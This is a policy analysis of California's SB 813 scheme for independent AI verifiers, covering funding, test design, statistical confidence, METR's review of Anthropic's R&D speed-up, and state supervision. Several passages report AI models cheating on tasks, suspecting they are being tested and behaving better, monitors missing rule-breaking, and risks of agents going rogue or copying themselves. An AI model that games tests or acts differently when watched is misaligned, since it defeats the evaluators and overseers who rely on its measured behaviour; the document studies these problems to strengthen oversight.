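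Random assignment would do more to protect a verifier's independence, even if the developer still paid, because a harsh report would not affect whether the verifier got its next job. The draw would have to be limited to IVOs with the right expertise, adequate security and no conflict with the developer. But SB 813 is voluntary, so a developer that drew a strict verifier could withdraw. Developers could address this by publicly committing, before the first draw, to several years of assessments. SB 813 gives the agency no power to assign verifiers, but it does not stop a group of developers from asking a neutral body to do so.

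Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a fund that hires the verifiers. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, quoted in the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, suggests either this or government funding. A pool works only if developers do not control its board and cannot stop paying because they dislike a report, and a law is the surest way to guarantee both. Government funding would end verifiers' financial dependence on developers but expose them to budget cuts.

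Neither kind of fund would have solved METR's problem, because OpenAI would still have controlled the records no matter who paid the investigators. Some of the money might even go to the assessed company, since an investigator with a public grant who needed $400,000 worth of OpenAI credits would have to buy them from OpenAI. It would make more sense for every developer to supply computing to its verifiers on standard terms, so that no verifier would feel indebted for it.

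Publication rights are the easiest remedy, and the agency could require them now, since SB 813 mentions "contractual safeguards" to protect a verifier's independence. OpenAI had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol in June, as it had with the report on GPT-5. The June post still reported the model's record of cheating, so approval does not always remove unfavorable findings, but readers cannot know what an earlier draft contained. The August terms were better, because METR could describe the limits on its work and say whether the redactions mattered.

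Anthropic's framework would go further and let evaluators publish nearly anything that is not confidential, including complaints about how the developer behaved during the review. An IVO's contract could give the developer ten working days to ask the IVO to remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but leave the wording of the conclusions to the IVO. The report could also state what the developer had refused to show and what share of the IVO's income came from the developer. Illinois already requires a similar disclosure from auditors of frontier developers, whose reports must describe any conflicts of interest among the staff involved.

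The choice of remedy will matter more if verification becomes compulsory. Illinois's annual audits and the twice-yearly audits in the federal draft of June 2026 are mandatory, but the audited company chooses its auditor, as in Gujarat before the experiment. A compulsory scheme would also bring in the developers that least want a strict assessment. But those developers could no longer refuse a verifier they had not chosen, so random assignment would become much more practical.

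## How to assess an AI system's risks and what the results support

SB 813 sets detailed rules for who may assess an AI system but almost none for how to assess one. It prescribes no test, list of risks or pass mark. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, the agency decides whether these show enough expertise, and each IVO then agrees with its client on what to examine. The two-tier standards that McNerney dropped in August would have settled some of these choices in advance.

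Two competent IVOs could therefore assess the same tutoring app for different risks. One might check whether the app leaks pupils' records, and the other how often it teaches incorrect algebra. If neither found anything serious, the school district would have two reports that look similar but cover different risks.

Some of this freedom is unavoidable, because a résumé-screening program and a model that can hack into a bank have almost no tests in common. But the agency could standardize what IVOs disclose without standardizing how they test. It could require every IVO to list the risks it examined and the ones it left out. It could also require each IVO to write down what result would count as a failure before testing starts, because an IVO that sets its pass mark after seeing the scores can pass any system.

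### Unreleased models and the words "in operation"

The agency's criteria cover an IVO's work on AI systems "in operation". The most useful reading of that phrase is any working system, not just one on sale. Section 8898.4 of the chaptered text on GovBuddy could support a narrower reading, because it refers separately to developing, deploying and operating a system, as if operation were its own stage.

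The bill's history supports the opposite reading. The California Assembly committee's analysis shows that the June 2026 version used the same phrase to introduce a list of things to assess, including foreseeable risks from a system's development. McNerney later removed the list, but he removed all the safety standards with it, so the deletion is weak evidence that he wanted to exclude development.

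Models that a company uses only internally are the easier case. An AI agent that writes code for a developer's own staff is plainly operating, even if no customer sees it. Such agents can also be risky. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of the danger that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might go rogue. A finished model in its last tests before release also fits the phrase fairly well, but a half-trained model that nobody is using fits it badly.

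The phrase only describes what the agency looks for in a verifier. No clause stops an IVO from assessing an unreleased model if the developer agrees. An audit is relevant evidence in court if it followed a standard identified under the law, but an injured person could use the phrase to argue that standards for systems in operation do not cover tests from before the launch. The agency could prevent that dispute by defining the phrase to include internal use and testing before release.

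### Defining the system and choosing the risks

Suppose a pharmacy chain plans to offer its customers a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The chain rents a general-purpose model from a frontier developer, then adds written instructions, a drug database and a filter that passes difficult questions to a pharmacist. The chain expects a million questions a year.

The verifier first has to define what it is assessing. A good score for the rented model alone would not show much, because the database could be out of date or the filter could miss half the difficult questions. The verifier should test all four parts together and record the version of each. It also has to define the use by finding out what customers will ask, whatever the terms of service allow. For example, parents will ask about a child's dose even if the chain intended the chatbot for adults.

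Working backward from a harm helps the verifier choose which risks to assess. Suppose a customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. Taking both can cause serious bleeding. The customer comes to harm only if the model fails to flag the danger, the filter lets the answer through, and the customer acts on it. The verifier can measure the first two steps directly and ask pharmacists about the third. The verifier needs to work out a separate chain of events for other harms, such as a stranger getting the chatbot to reveal someone else's prescriptions.

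A verifier can use published lists of risks to find ones it has missed, but these lists suit some systems much better than others. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers dishonest models, agents that go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools, and agents that escape and copy themselves. A developer that gives agents the run of its own servers needs tests for all of these. The pharmacy chain needs few of those tests, and a list written for frontier models is unlikely to cover the risks of specific drugs such as warfarin.

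The client knows its system best and will have views on which risks matter, but it should not make the final decision about which ones to assess. OpenAI, for example, limited METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents to seven questions, none of which covered how well the company's safeguards had worked.

### What each kind of access can reveal

The verifier and the client then have to agree on access. Different kinds of access answer different questions.

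| What the verifier can use | What it can find out | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How the system treats ordinary users | Whether the model or a filter blocked a request; anything unreleased |
| The model with its safeguards off | What an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards | How often real users try |
| The model's written reasoning and activity logs | How a failure unfolded, and sometimes whether the model suspected a test | Reasoning that the model did not write down; logs that the company left out |
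| Internal records and staff | Past incidents, and test results for unreleased models | Records that nobody mentions |
| The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Whether further training brings out a dangerous ability | How people use the model in practice |

Logs of real conversations would probably be more useful than the weights for assessing the pharmacy chatbot. If a frontier model might help someone make a weapon, the verifier needs to test a version without safeguards. If it sees only refusals, it cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it and withholds it.

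In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, published *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes four AI assurance levels for grading the depth of an audit. At the first, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the fourth, they check continuously, using methods that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive them. AVERI recommended the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

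An assurance level describes how much a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion, not how safe the system is. A brief audit can uncover a serious danger that a deeper audit then confirms. Assurance levels would still help buyers, who might otherwise give a two-day review of the public product the same weight as a three-month audit inside the company.

Developers will also want to know that a verifier can keep their information secret. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A small IVO could copy these practices at little cost.

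### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows that a verifier can learn a lot from deep access, though the public may see little of what it learns. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps build a better one, capabilities could grow faster than anyone can check them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal data on training, and interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR calling this access "unprecedented". According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equal to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews between 12 August and 29 October. That is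 roughly half a year's work for one person. METR took no payment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyze data.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the evaluators did not try out the unreleased models and had not asked to. They saw records that almost no outsider sees, but they could not type a question into the models, as any customer can with a released one. A report should therefore list a verifier's access item by item, because a single label such as "deep" would have hidden this gap.

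#### How fast Anthropic's models were improving

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
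|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores from all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment, including redacted evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reported that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to what the public scores can show. The low end of that range would mean that Anthropic had hardly sped up.

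The evaluators guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but stressed that this was very uncertain. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Access to unreleased models changed the result. Mowshowitz observed that the internal models' scores rule out the view that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and then returned to its old pace. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

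#### A threshold of two

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Its central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

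The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a twofold speedup. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained that Anthropic reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, believed that Anthropic had crossed it by November. Anthropic stated in its amended securities filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had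 observed from current models.

A measurement with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 could not have shown whether the true figure was above or below two. A company that sets a threshold like this also needs to decide in advance what it will do if the range includes the threshold. An IVO could ask to see that rule before measurement begins.

#### What the redactions hid

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Bot Mutiny reported that this included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

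Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers speed up their AI research. That is a serious reason, since faster AI research is the risk METR was studying. But the redactions leave readers with only the conclusion and the weaker part of the evidence. They have to trust METR for the rest, which METR itself considered far from ideal. Redactions don't always remove such important evidence. In the four-company pilot earlier in the year, METR said that, apart from exceptions it noted, nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions.

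A second verifier or a government official could read the full version without publishing it. Mowshowitz supported a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. An IVO could arrange for a second reader without a subpoena by naming one in its contract.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check before METR reached a conclusion on it. The check would have shown how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. A dropped check is worse than a redaction in one respect, because not even the verifier learns the answer. An IVO's contract should fix the scope at the start and let the IVO disclose anything the client later withdraws.

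### Measures and safeguards

A measure should be as close as possible to the harm. The pharmacy chatbot might score 98% on a licensing exam and still miss the warfarin question, because customers don't phrase questions the way the exam does. A better measure is the share of questions about dangerous combinations that get no clear warning. Two pharmacists should mark the answers separately. The verifier should also count needless warnings, because a chatbot that warned about everything would never miss a danger, but customers would soon stop reading its warnings.

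Similar-sounding measures can produce very different results. Brinsa reported that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's most capable internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. That is six times METR's estimate of how much faster the models were improving. Both figures could be right, since writing code faster does not shorten a training run, but METR gave the polls very little weight. METR (2026) had also judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey whose sample size, questions and framing METR criticized.

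Tests also become less useful as models improve. Once models get nearly every task on a benchmark right, it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. A verifier that bought a set of tests in 2027 might have to replace most of it by 2028.

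Verifiers need to test safeguards separately. Suppose the chatbot's model misses 5% of dangerous combinations when the filter is off, and the filter catches 96% of those misses, so that only 0.2% reach customers. If the filter fails, that rate rises to 5%. A verifier that tested only the complete system would not know how much depended on the filter.

Someone then has to mark the results. Two pharmacists can mark 3,000 answers, but for much larger tests a verifier will probably use AI, which also makes mistakes. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used an AI monitor to look for models that broke the rules of its tests. It estimated how many known cases the monitor missed and treats the rates of rule-breaking it found as lower bounds. If a monitor catches 80% of failures and flags 40, the true number is probably about 50.

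Some mistakes in testing make a model look more capable than it is. NIST describes agents that solved a task by finding information they would not have had in the setting the test was meant to copy. A verifier that checks only final answers would count this as skill.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose the verifier asks the chatbot 300 questions about dangerous combinations and gets a clear warning every time. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the chatbot fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. When *n* is large, this bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

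If a chatbot has no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. A chatbot that failed 1% of the time would answer 300 questions without a failure only about one time in 20.

| Trials | Failures | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this allows in a million similar uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
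| 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% | 2,600 |
| 3,000,000 | 0 | 0.0001% | 1 |

So a verifier can run 3,000 trials without a single failure and still be unable to rule out 1,000 failures in a million uses. With three failures in 3,000 trials, the best single estimate is 0.1%. The bound is higher, at about 0.26%, because a chatbot with a somewhat worse failure rate could easily have been lucky. (The shortcut 3/*n* works only when there are no failures. For three failures, the 3 becomes about 7.75.)

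The last row has too many answers for people to mark. At one minute each, a pharmacist would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, to mark three million answers.

A client can also invalidate the calculation after the test by publishing only favorable results. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% and the client pays for 20 separate batches of 300 trials. The chance that at least one batch has no failures is about 63%, and the client could publish only that batch. The client could also correct the three answers that failed and ask the verifier to repeat the same 3,000 questions. A perfect score on the second attempt would show only that the client had fixed those three answers. The verifier would need new questions to learn whether the client had fixed the underlying problem.

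### Why the real failure rate can be higher

The bounds in the table assume independent trials that resemble real use. Suppose the 300 questions are really ten questions, each asked 30 times. If the chatbot always treats a given question the same way, the verifier has only ten independent results, and the upper bound is about 26% instead of 1%.

Even independent test questions may differ from the ones customers ask. Pharmacists who write test questions spell drug names correctly. Suppose 5% of customers misspell them, and the chatbot misses the danger in a tenth of those customers' questions. In a million questions about dangerous combinations, misspellings alone would cause 5,000 failures, five times the number that 3,000 trials without a failure seemed to allow. The best remedy would be to test the chatbot on a random sample of real questions, with customers' names removed. There are no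 real questions before launch, so the verifier could let a few hundred customers try the chatbot while a pharmacist watches.

Attackers are a harder problem because they choose their questions to make the system fail. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also learn from each refusal, so their later attempts are likely to be better. In the public contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK AISI, which offered $171,800 in prizes, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The success rate per attempt is a poor measure of this kind of risk. It is more useful to know how many hours a skilled team needed to defeat the safeguards, and whether the developer would have noticed them trying.

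A result also applies only to the version the verifier tested. If the frontier developer updates the model that the pharmacy chain rents, the chatbot may behave differently even though the chain has changed nothing. The verifier could rerun a few hundred questions after each update and repeat the full assessment only if the answers change noticeably.

The most troubling problem is that some models can detect when they are being tested. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had expressed suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated tester. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its measured failure rate will be too low, and running more trials will make that rate look more precise without correcting it. The verifier can make its tests more realistic, read the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, and compare the results with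 behavior after launch. None of these methods is reliable if the model does not reveal its suspicions.

### What a comparison of 25 scenarios can show

A buyer may care less about the exact failure rate than about which model is better. Suppose a testing company reports that, across 25 scenarios, AI agent A cheats on its tasks in 1% of runs, agent B in 4% and agent C in 52%.

If all 25 scenarios count equally, the gap between A and B could come entirely from one of them. B would score 4% if it always cheated in that scenario and never in the others, and A would score 1% if it cheated there a quarter of the time and never elsewhere. The scores are therefore weak evidence that A would cheat less than B on some other task.

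The gap between the top and the bottom is much harder to dismiss. C must have cheated in at least 13 of the 25 scenarios to reach 52%. A company choosing an agent would have good reason to avoid C, or at least to watch it closely.

More runs of the same 25 scenarios would measure behavior in those scenarios more precisely, but they would not show what happens in others. Different tests can also produce different rankings. For example, an agent that cheats only when it gets stuck will look honest if every task in the comparison is solvable. A buyer would benefit from trying the leading agents on some of its own tasks, including a few that are impossible.

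The scores also don't measure danger. An agent that cheats half the time on harmless puzzles may do less damage than one that cheats once while managing a hospital's network.

### Judging the remaining risk and stating the limits

Suppose 20,000 of the million questions that the pharmacy chain expects each year concern dangerous combinations. If the verifier saw three failures in 3,000 trials, the best estimate is 20 missed warnings a year and the upper bound is 52. Not every missed warning will injure someone, because a pharmacist may notice the problem when the customer comes to pay. But the verifier should not count on this without evidence, because a customer whom the chatbot has just reassured has less reason to ask the pharmacist.

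Statistics cannot determine whether 52 missed warnings are too many. If customers would otherwise have guessed, the chatbot may prevent more injuries than it causes. SB 813 sets no limit, so the chain has to choose one. The verifier should report who chose the limit and whether they had already seen the results.

Catastrophic risks are harder to judge because a verifier cannot, for example, run repeated trials of a biological attack and count how many succeed. It can only test parts of the process, such as whether the model helps with the steps where amateurs usually fail, and reason about the rest. The case for low risk is strongest when skilled testers cannot get useful help from the model even with its safeguards off. Once a model can give that help, the conclusion depends on how long its safeguards will hold up against attackers who keep probing them, and careful experts may disagree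 widely about that. A verifier should publish its reasoning and a range of estimates, since a single score would hide the disagreement.

For the pharmacy chatbot, the main finding might read as follows:

> In March 2028, pharmacists asked version 4.2 of the chatbot 3,000 questions in English about dangerous drug combinations. The chatbot gave no clear warning in three cases, which suggests a failure rate below about 0.26% for similar questions. We did not test other languages or attempts to obtain customers' records, and the company did not let us see real conversations. These results no longer apply if the model, instructions, database or filter changes.

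People tend to drop limits like these when they repeat a result. METR's estimate for Anthropic concerned well-specified tasks, but AP (2026) left that limit out of the summary above its report, which stated only that the company was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. A verifier can make this less likely by putting the most important limit in the same sentence as the result.

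## How the state supervises verifiers and removes them

An IVO's only regular duty to the state under SB 813 is to send an annual report to the Government Operations Agency and the Legislature. The agency can suspend or terminate an IVO's designation under procedures it has yet to write. SB 813 does not give the agency inspectors or a right to see an IVO's files, and an IVO does not have to tell the agency about a problem before its next report.

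### The annual report

Section 8898.3, which GovBuddy reproduces, requires an IVO's report to cover its methods, changes in governance or funding that bear on its independence, and changes to its application. The report is due "annually, and no sooner than 12 months after initial designation". If the agency designates an IVO on 1 September 2027, the first report cannot be due before 1 September 2028, but no clause settles whether a report in December 2028 would be late. The agency should set a deadline and ask for prompt notice of important changes, because an IVO that sold a stake to a frontier developer in October 2027 could otherwise wait 11 months to disclose it.

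The report covers the IVO itself and need not disclose what the IVO found about any AI system. The January 2026 version of the bill, according to CalMatters' record of it, would have required combined results, the fixes each IVO had prescribed and whether companies had made them. Illinois lets its attorney general and emergency management officials read the audit reports on frontier developers, according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis. The federal draft of June 2026 would send IVOs' results to a federal center, which would publish summaries. California's scheme is voluntary, and companies will be more willing to hire an IVO that does not have to pass its findings to the state. But officials cannot tell from a summary of an IVO's methods whether the IVO followed them.

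An IVO may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In any published version, it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

This clause closely follows one in SB 53 that lets developers redact documents they publish, but it applies to documents that IVOs "provide", which include the annual report they give the agency. On a literal reading, the agency may receive only the redacted version, and no clause entitles it to see the rest. The IVO would then keep the unredacted report for five years, but nobody outside the IVO would have a right to read it. The agency could avoid this by requiring IVOs to submit a confidential, unredacted copy as a condition of designation.

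The signed law's five-year retention rule covers only redacted information, so the agency will have to decide how long an IVO must keep its test logs. The January text required IVOs to keep every document related to their work under the law for ten years.

### Six reasons to consider removal

The agency's procedures must allow it to consider six factors when it decides whether to suspend or terminate a designation, but none of them leads to removal automatically.

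| Matter | A sign of it | Would the annual report reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to follow appropriate standards | The IVO promised 3,000 trials and ran 300 | No, because it only summarizes the methods |
| Material misrepresentation in the application, audit reports or required disclosures | An expert named in the application never worked for the IVO | Only if a later report contradicts the earlier claim |
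| Conflicts of interest that impair independence | A developer buys a stake in the IVO | Yes, for changes in funding or governance; probably not for an employee's shares |
| Failure to keep adequate documentation | The IVO cannot produce the logs behind a result | No |
| Conduct that casts reasonable doubt on integrity, objectivity or competence | Another team easily finds a serious flaw that the IVO missed | No |
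| Lapses in cybersecurity | A client's unreleased model appears online | No, unless the lapse changes something in the application |

The report could leave out a lot even about conflicts of interest. Larkspur, the imaginary IVO that earned 40% of its income from one developer, could argue that larger payments from an existing client were not a change in its "sources of funding".

The first matter in the table depends on the phrase "appropriate standards," which no longer refers to any particular standards. In the June 2026 version, it included standards that the proposed commission would write. McNerney removed those standards in August but kept the phrase. The agency could define it as its own criteria plus the methods each IVO has said it will use.

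The list also omits a ground from the January text, which would have let the state revoke a designation if advances in technology had made the IVO's methods obsolete. An honest, careful IVO still using its 2027 tests in 2030 does not clearly fall under any of the six matters. The agency could address this by updating its criteria, which it must review regularly anyway, and requiring existing IVOs to meet the new ones.

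Cybersecurity was not on the list that the Assembly committee analyzed in July and was added later. An annual report is least useful for this subject, because the agency needs to hear about a stolen model within days.

### What the law leaves out

The Business Software Alliance (2026) complained in a letter to McNerney that applicants do not need a minimum level of experience, a record of successful assessments, accreditation or independently validated methods. Loose entry requirements would matter less if the state watched IVOs closely afterward, but SB 813 leaves both the requirements and most of the supervision to the agency.

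| Missing from SB 813 | Could the agency add it? |
|---|---|
| A fixed term | Probably, by making IVOs show that they meet each revised set of criteria; an automatic expiry is riskier, because lawmakers removed a three-year term from the bill |
| Inspections | Probably, if applicants have to consent to them |
| Repeat testing of an IVO's work | Yes, on a system that the agency supplies; on a client's system, only with the client's permission |
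| A public complaint channel | Yes |
| Penalties short of suspension | Warnings and correction plans, probably; fines would need a new law |

Inspections are the most valuable of these and the hardest to pay for. A general state law lets department heads subpoena records on subjects within their jurisdiction. The agency might be able to use it, but would still need staff who could understand the records. Accreditation could provide some of this oversight. International rules require accreditation bodies to assess the organizations they accredit at least every two years and fully reassess them at least every five. If the agency required accreditation under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, it would get periodic visits and something close to a fixed term without hiring any inspectors. Accreditors know little about frontier models, though, so the agency would still have to check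 technical skill by occasionally giving IVOs a model with a hidden flaw.

A complaint channel needs little more than a web form and someone to read the complaints. AB 1405 has a complaint and removal process, but it is for registered compliance auditors. The people most likely to complain about an IVO are its former staff, clients and rivals. A member of the public harmed by an AI system would first have to find out which IVO had examined it. The January version of SB 813 required the agency to publish a list of IVOs, but the current version does not. The agency should publish one anyway, with each IVO's current status.

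Adding lighter penalties would make supervision more credible. If officials can only suspend an IVO or do nothing, they will probably overlook small faults, especially in a field such as biology, where two or three IVOs may do all the verification. The federal draft avoids this by allowing its center to suspend, revoke "or otherwise" discipline an IVO. The agency could achieve some of the same effect by including warnings and correction deadlines in its procedures.

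### Inspecting accounting firms

Auditors of American public companies are also paid by the companies they examine. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, to inspect and discipline these auditors. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. Inspectors read the files from some of a firm's audits. Their main measure is the share of those audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

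That share is often high. The PCAOB put it at 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024 for all the firms it inspected. Among the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), it rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025 (Flook, 2026, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*). The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they inspected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

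PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the client's financial statements are materially misstated, so these figures don't show that a third or more of audited accounts are wrong. Inspectors also tend to pick riskier audits, so the rates do not describe a firm's work as a whole. The board found deficiencies in three of 64 Deloitte audits and, in a separate report by PCAOB (2026), eight of 64 KPMG audits, but with numbers this small, the gap could easily be chance.

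*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), an article on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, questioned the sudden fall to 8%. It calculated that the earlier trend would have led to about 17%, and noted that the PCAOB had not published a study explaining the improvement, although it had done so the year before. Ellis (2026) reported that the board's leadership had also been replaced and its budget cut. Its disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Gentler inspections might explain part of the fall to 8%, but they can hardly explain all of it, because the same board still found fault with a third of the audits it checked at BDO and Grant Thornton.

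So the rates are poor evidence that inspection makes auditors better. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) offers stronger evidence. Some foreign governments let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audited US-listed companies, and others refused. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that auditors are more willing to report bad news when inspectors may read their files.

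The rates do at least show that inspectors with access to the files keep finding faults, even in a licensed profession with detailed standards and two decades of inspections. AI verifiers have no such history, and the agency would be unwise to assume that their files have fewer faults because their annual reports look fine.

California could not copy the PCAOB's program, which had a budget of about $400 million in 2025. A deficiency rate would also be of little use for a verifier that completes ten assessments a year. If officials checked five assessments by a busier IVO and found nothing wrong, its true rate of faulty work could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Officials would learn more by reading two or three files closely.

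California could easily adopt one PCAOB practice. The board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months, then publishes them if the firm has not dealt with them, as it did with one report in March (PCAOB 2026). This would give an IVO a strong reason to fix a problem before its clients could read about it, without the agency having to suspend anyone.

### The PIP breast implants

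European law relies on private verifiers called notified bodies, which national authorities supervise. A manufacturer of riskier medical devices chooses and pays a notified body to check its products or quality system before it can sell the devices. A notified body can therefore keep a product off the market, which an IVO cannot do.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland of Germany, a separate company from TÜV SÜD. Between 1998 and 2006, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times. It announced every visit in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland did not have the implants tested or examine PIP's purchasing records, which could have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical gel.

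French officials found the unapproved silicone at the factory in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. PIP's founder went to prison for fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that, under the rules then in force, notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, though they did have to act on signs that a device might not meet the requirements. A Paris appeals court still found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The EU now requires unannounced visits at least once every five years, with tests of sample devices.

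The PIP case is a single example, well known because it went so badly, so it cannot show how often notified bodies fail. PIP also deceived its verifier, so the case is better evidence about trusting verifiers than about dishonest ones. But it does show how little a supervisor can learn from a verifier's description of its own methods, because TÜV Rheinland could have truthfully reported every year that it was visiting the factory and reviewing the quality system. The useful warnings came from surgeons, who had no part in the certification, which is a good argument for a complaint channel.

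In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with dangerous flaws, offered its paperwork to notified bodies, and found one willing to approve it. The agency could test IVOs in a similar way, with their general consent but without telling them when.

### From a complaint to a decision

Suppose Tamarack Review, an imaginary IVO, assesses a chatbot that a hospital group uses to sort patients' messages by urgency. In November 2028, it reports that two nurses each marked all 2,000 test answers and that the chatbot treated four urgent messages as routine. In March 2029, a former employee tells the agency that the nurses marked only 800 answers and an AI model marked the other 1,200.

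Tamarack's last annual report is no help, since it says only that "clinicians mark test answers".

| Date in 2029 | What happens | What SB 813 provides |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The former employee emails the agency | No complaint channel |
| 12 March | The agency asks for timesheets and marking logs | No right to see them, but Tamarack consented when it applied |
| 3 April | Tamarack sends the records | A duty to consider whether its documentation is adequate |
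| 23 April | A nurse working for the agency marks 200 of the disputed answers again | No repeat testing; the hospital group gives permission |
| 7 May | The agency sends Tamarack its findings and asks for a reply | No hearing or right to reply |
| 11 June | The agency decides | Suspension or termination |

The timesheets show 40 hours of marking. At a minute and a half per answer, that is enough for two nurses to mark 800 answers each. They would have needed 100 hours to each mark all 2,000.

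The agency's nurse checks a random sample of 200 of the 1,200 answers and finds six more urgent messages that the chatbot treated as routine, all of which the AI model had marked as correct. That suggests about 36 such failures among the 1,200, though anything from 13 to 77 is plausible. Including the four that Tamarack reported, the chatbot probably failed about 40 times in 2,000, or 2%, compared with the 0.2% Tamarack had given the hospital group.

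Tamarack replies that one of the nurses fell ill close to the deadline, so a manager switched to AI marking and forgot to change a standard paragraph in the report. The logs are consistent with this. The statement was still false, and it mattered, so the agency can treat it as a material misrepresentation and a failure to follow the IVO's own method. The documentation was adequate, since Tamarack's own records exposed the problem. The agency then compares the timesheets for Tamarack's nine other assessments with their reports and finds nothing wrong.

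The agency suspends Tamarack's designation until nurses have marked the 1,200 answers, the hospital group has a corrected report, and someone outside each project checks its report against the logs. A warning would be too light because the error made the chatbot look ten times safer than it was. Termination would be right if Tamarack had altered its logs or made the same error elsewhere.

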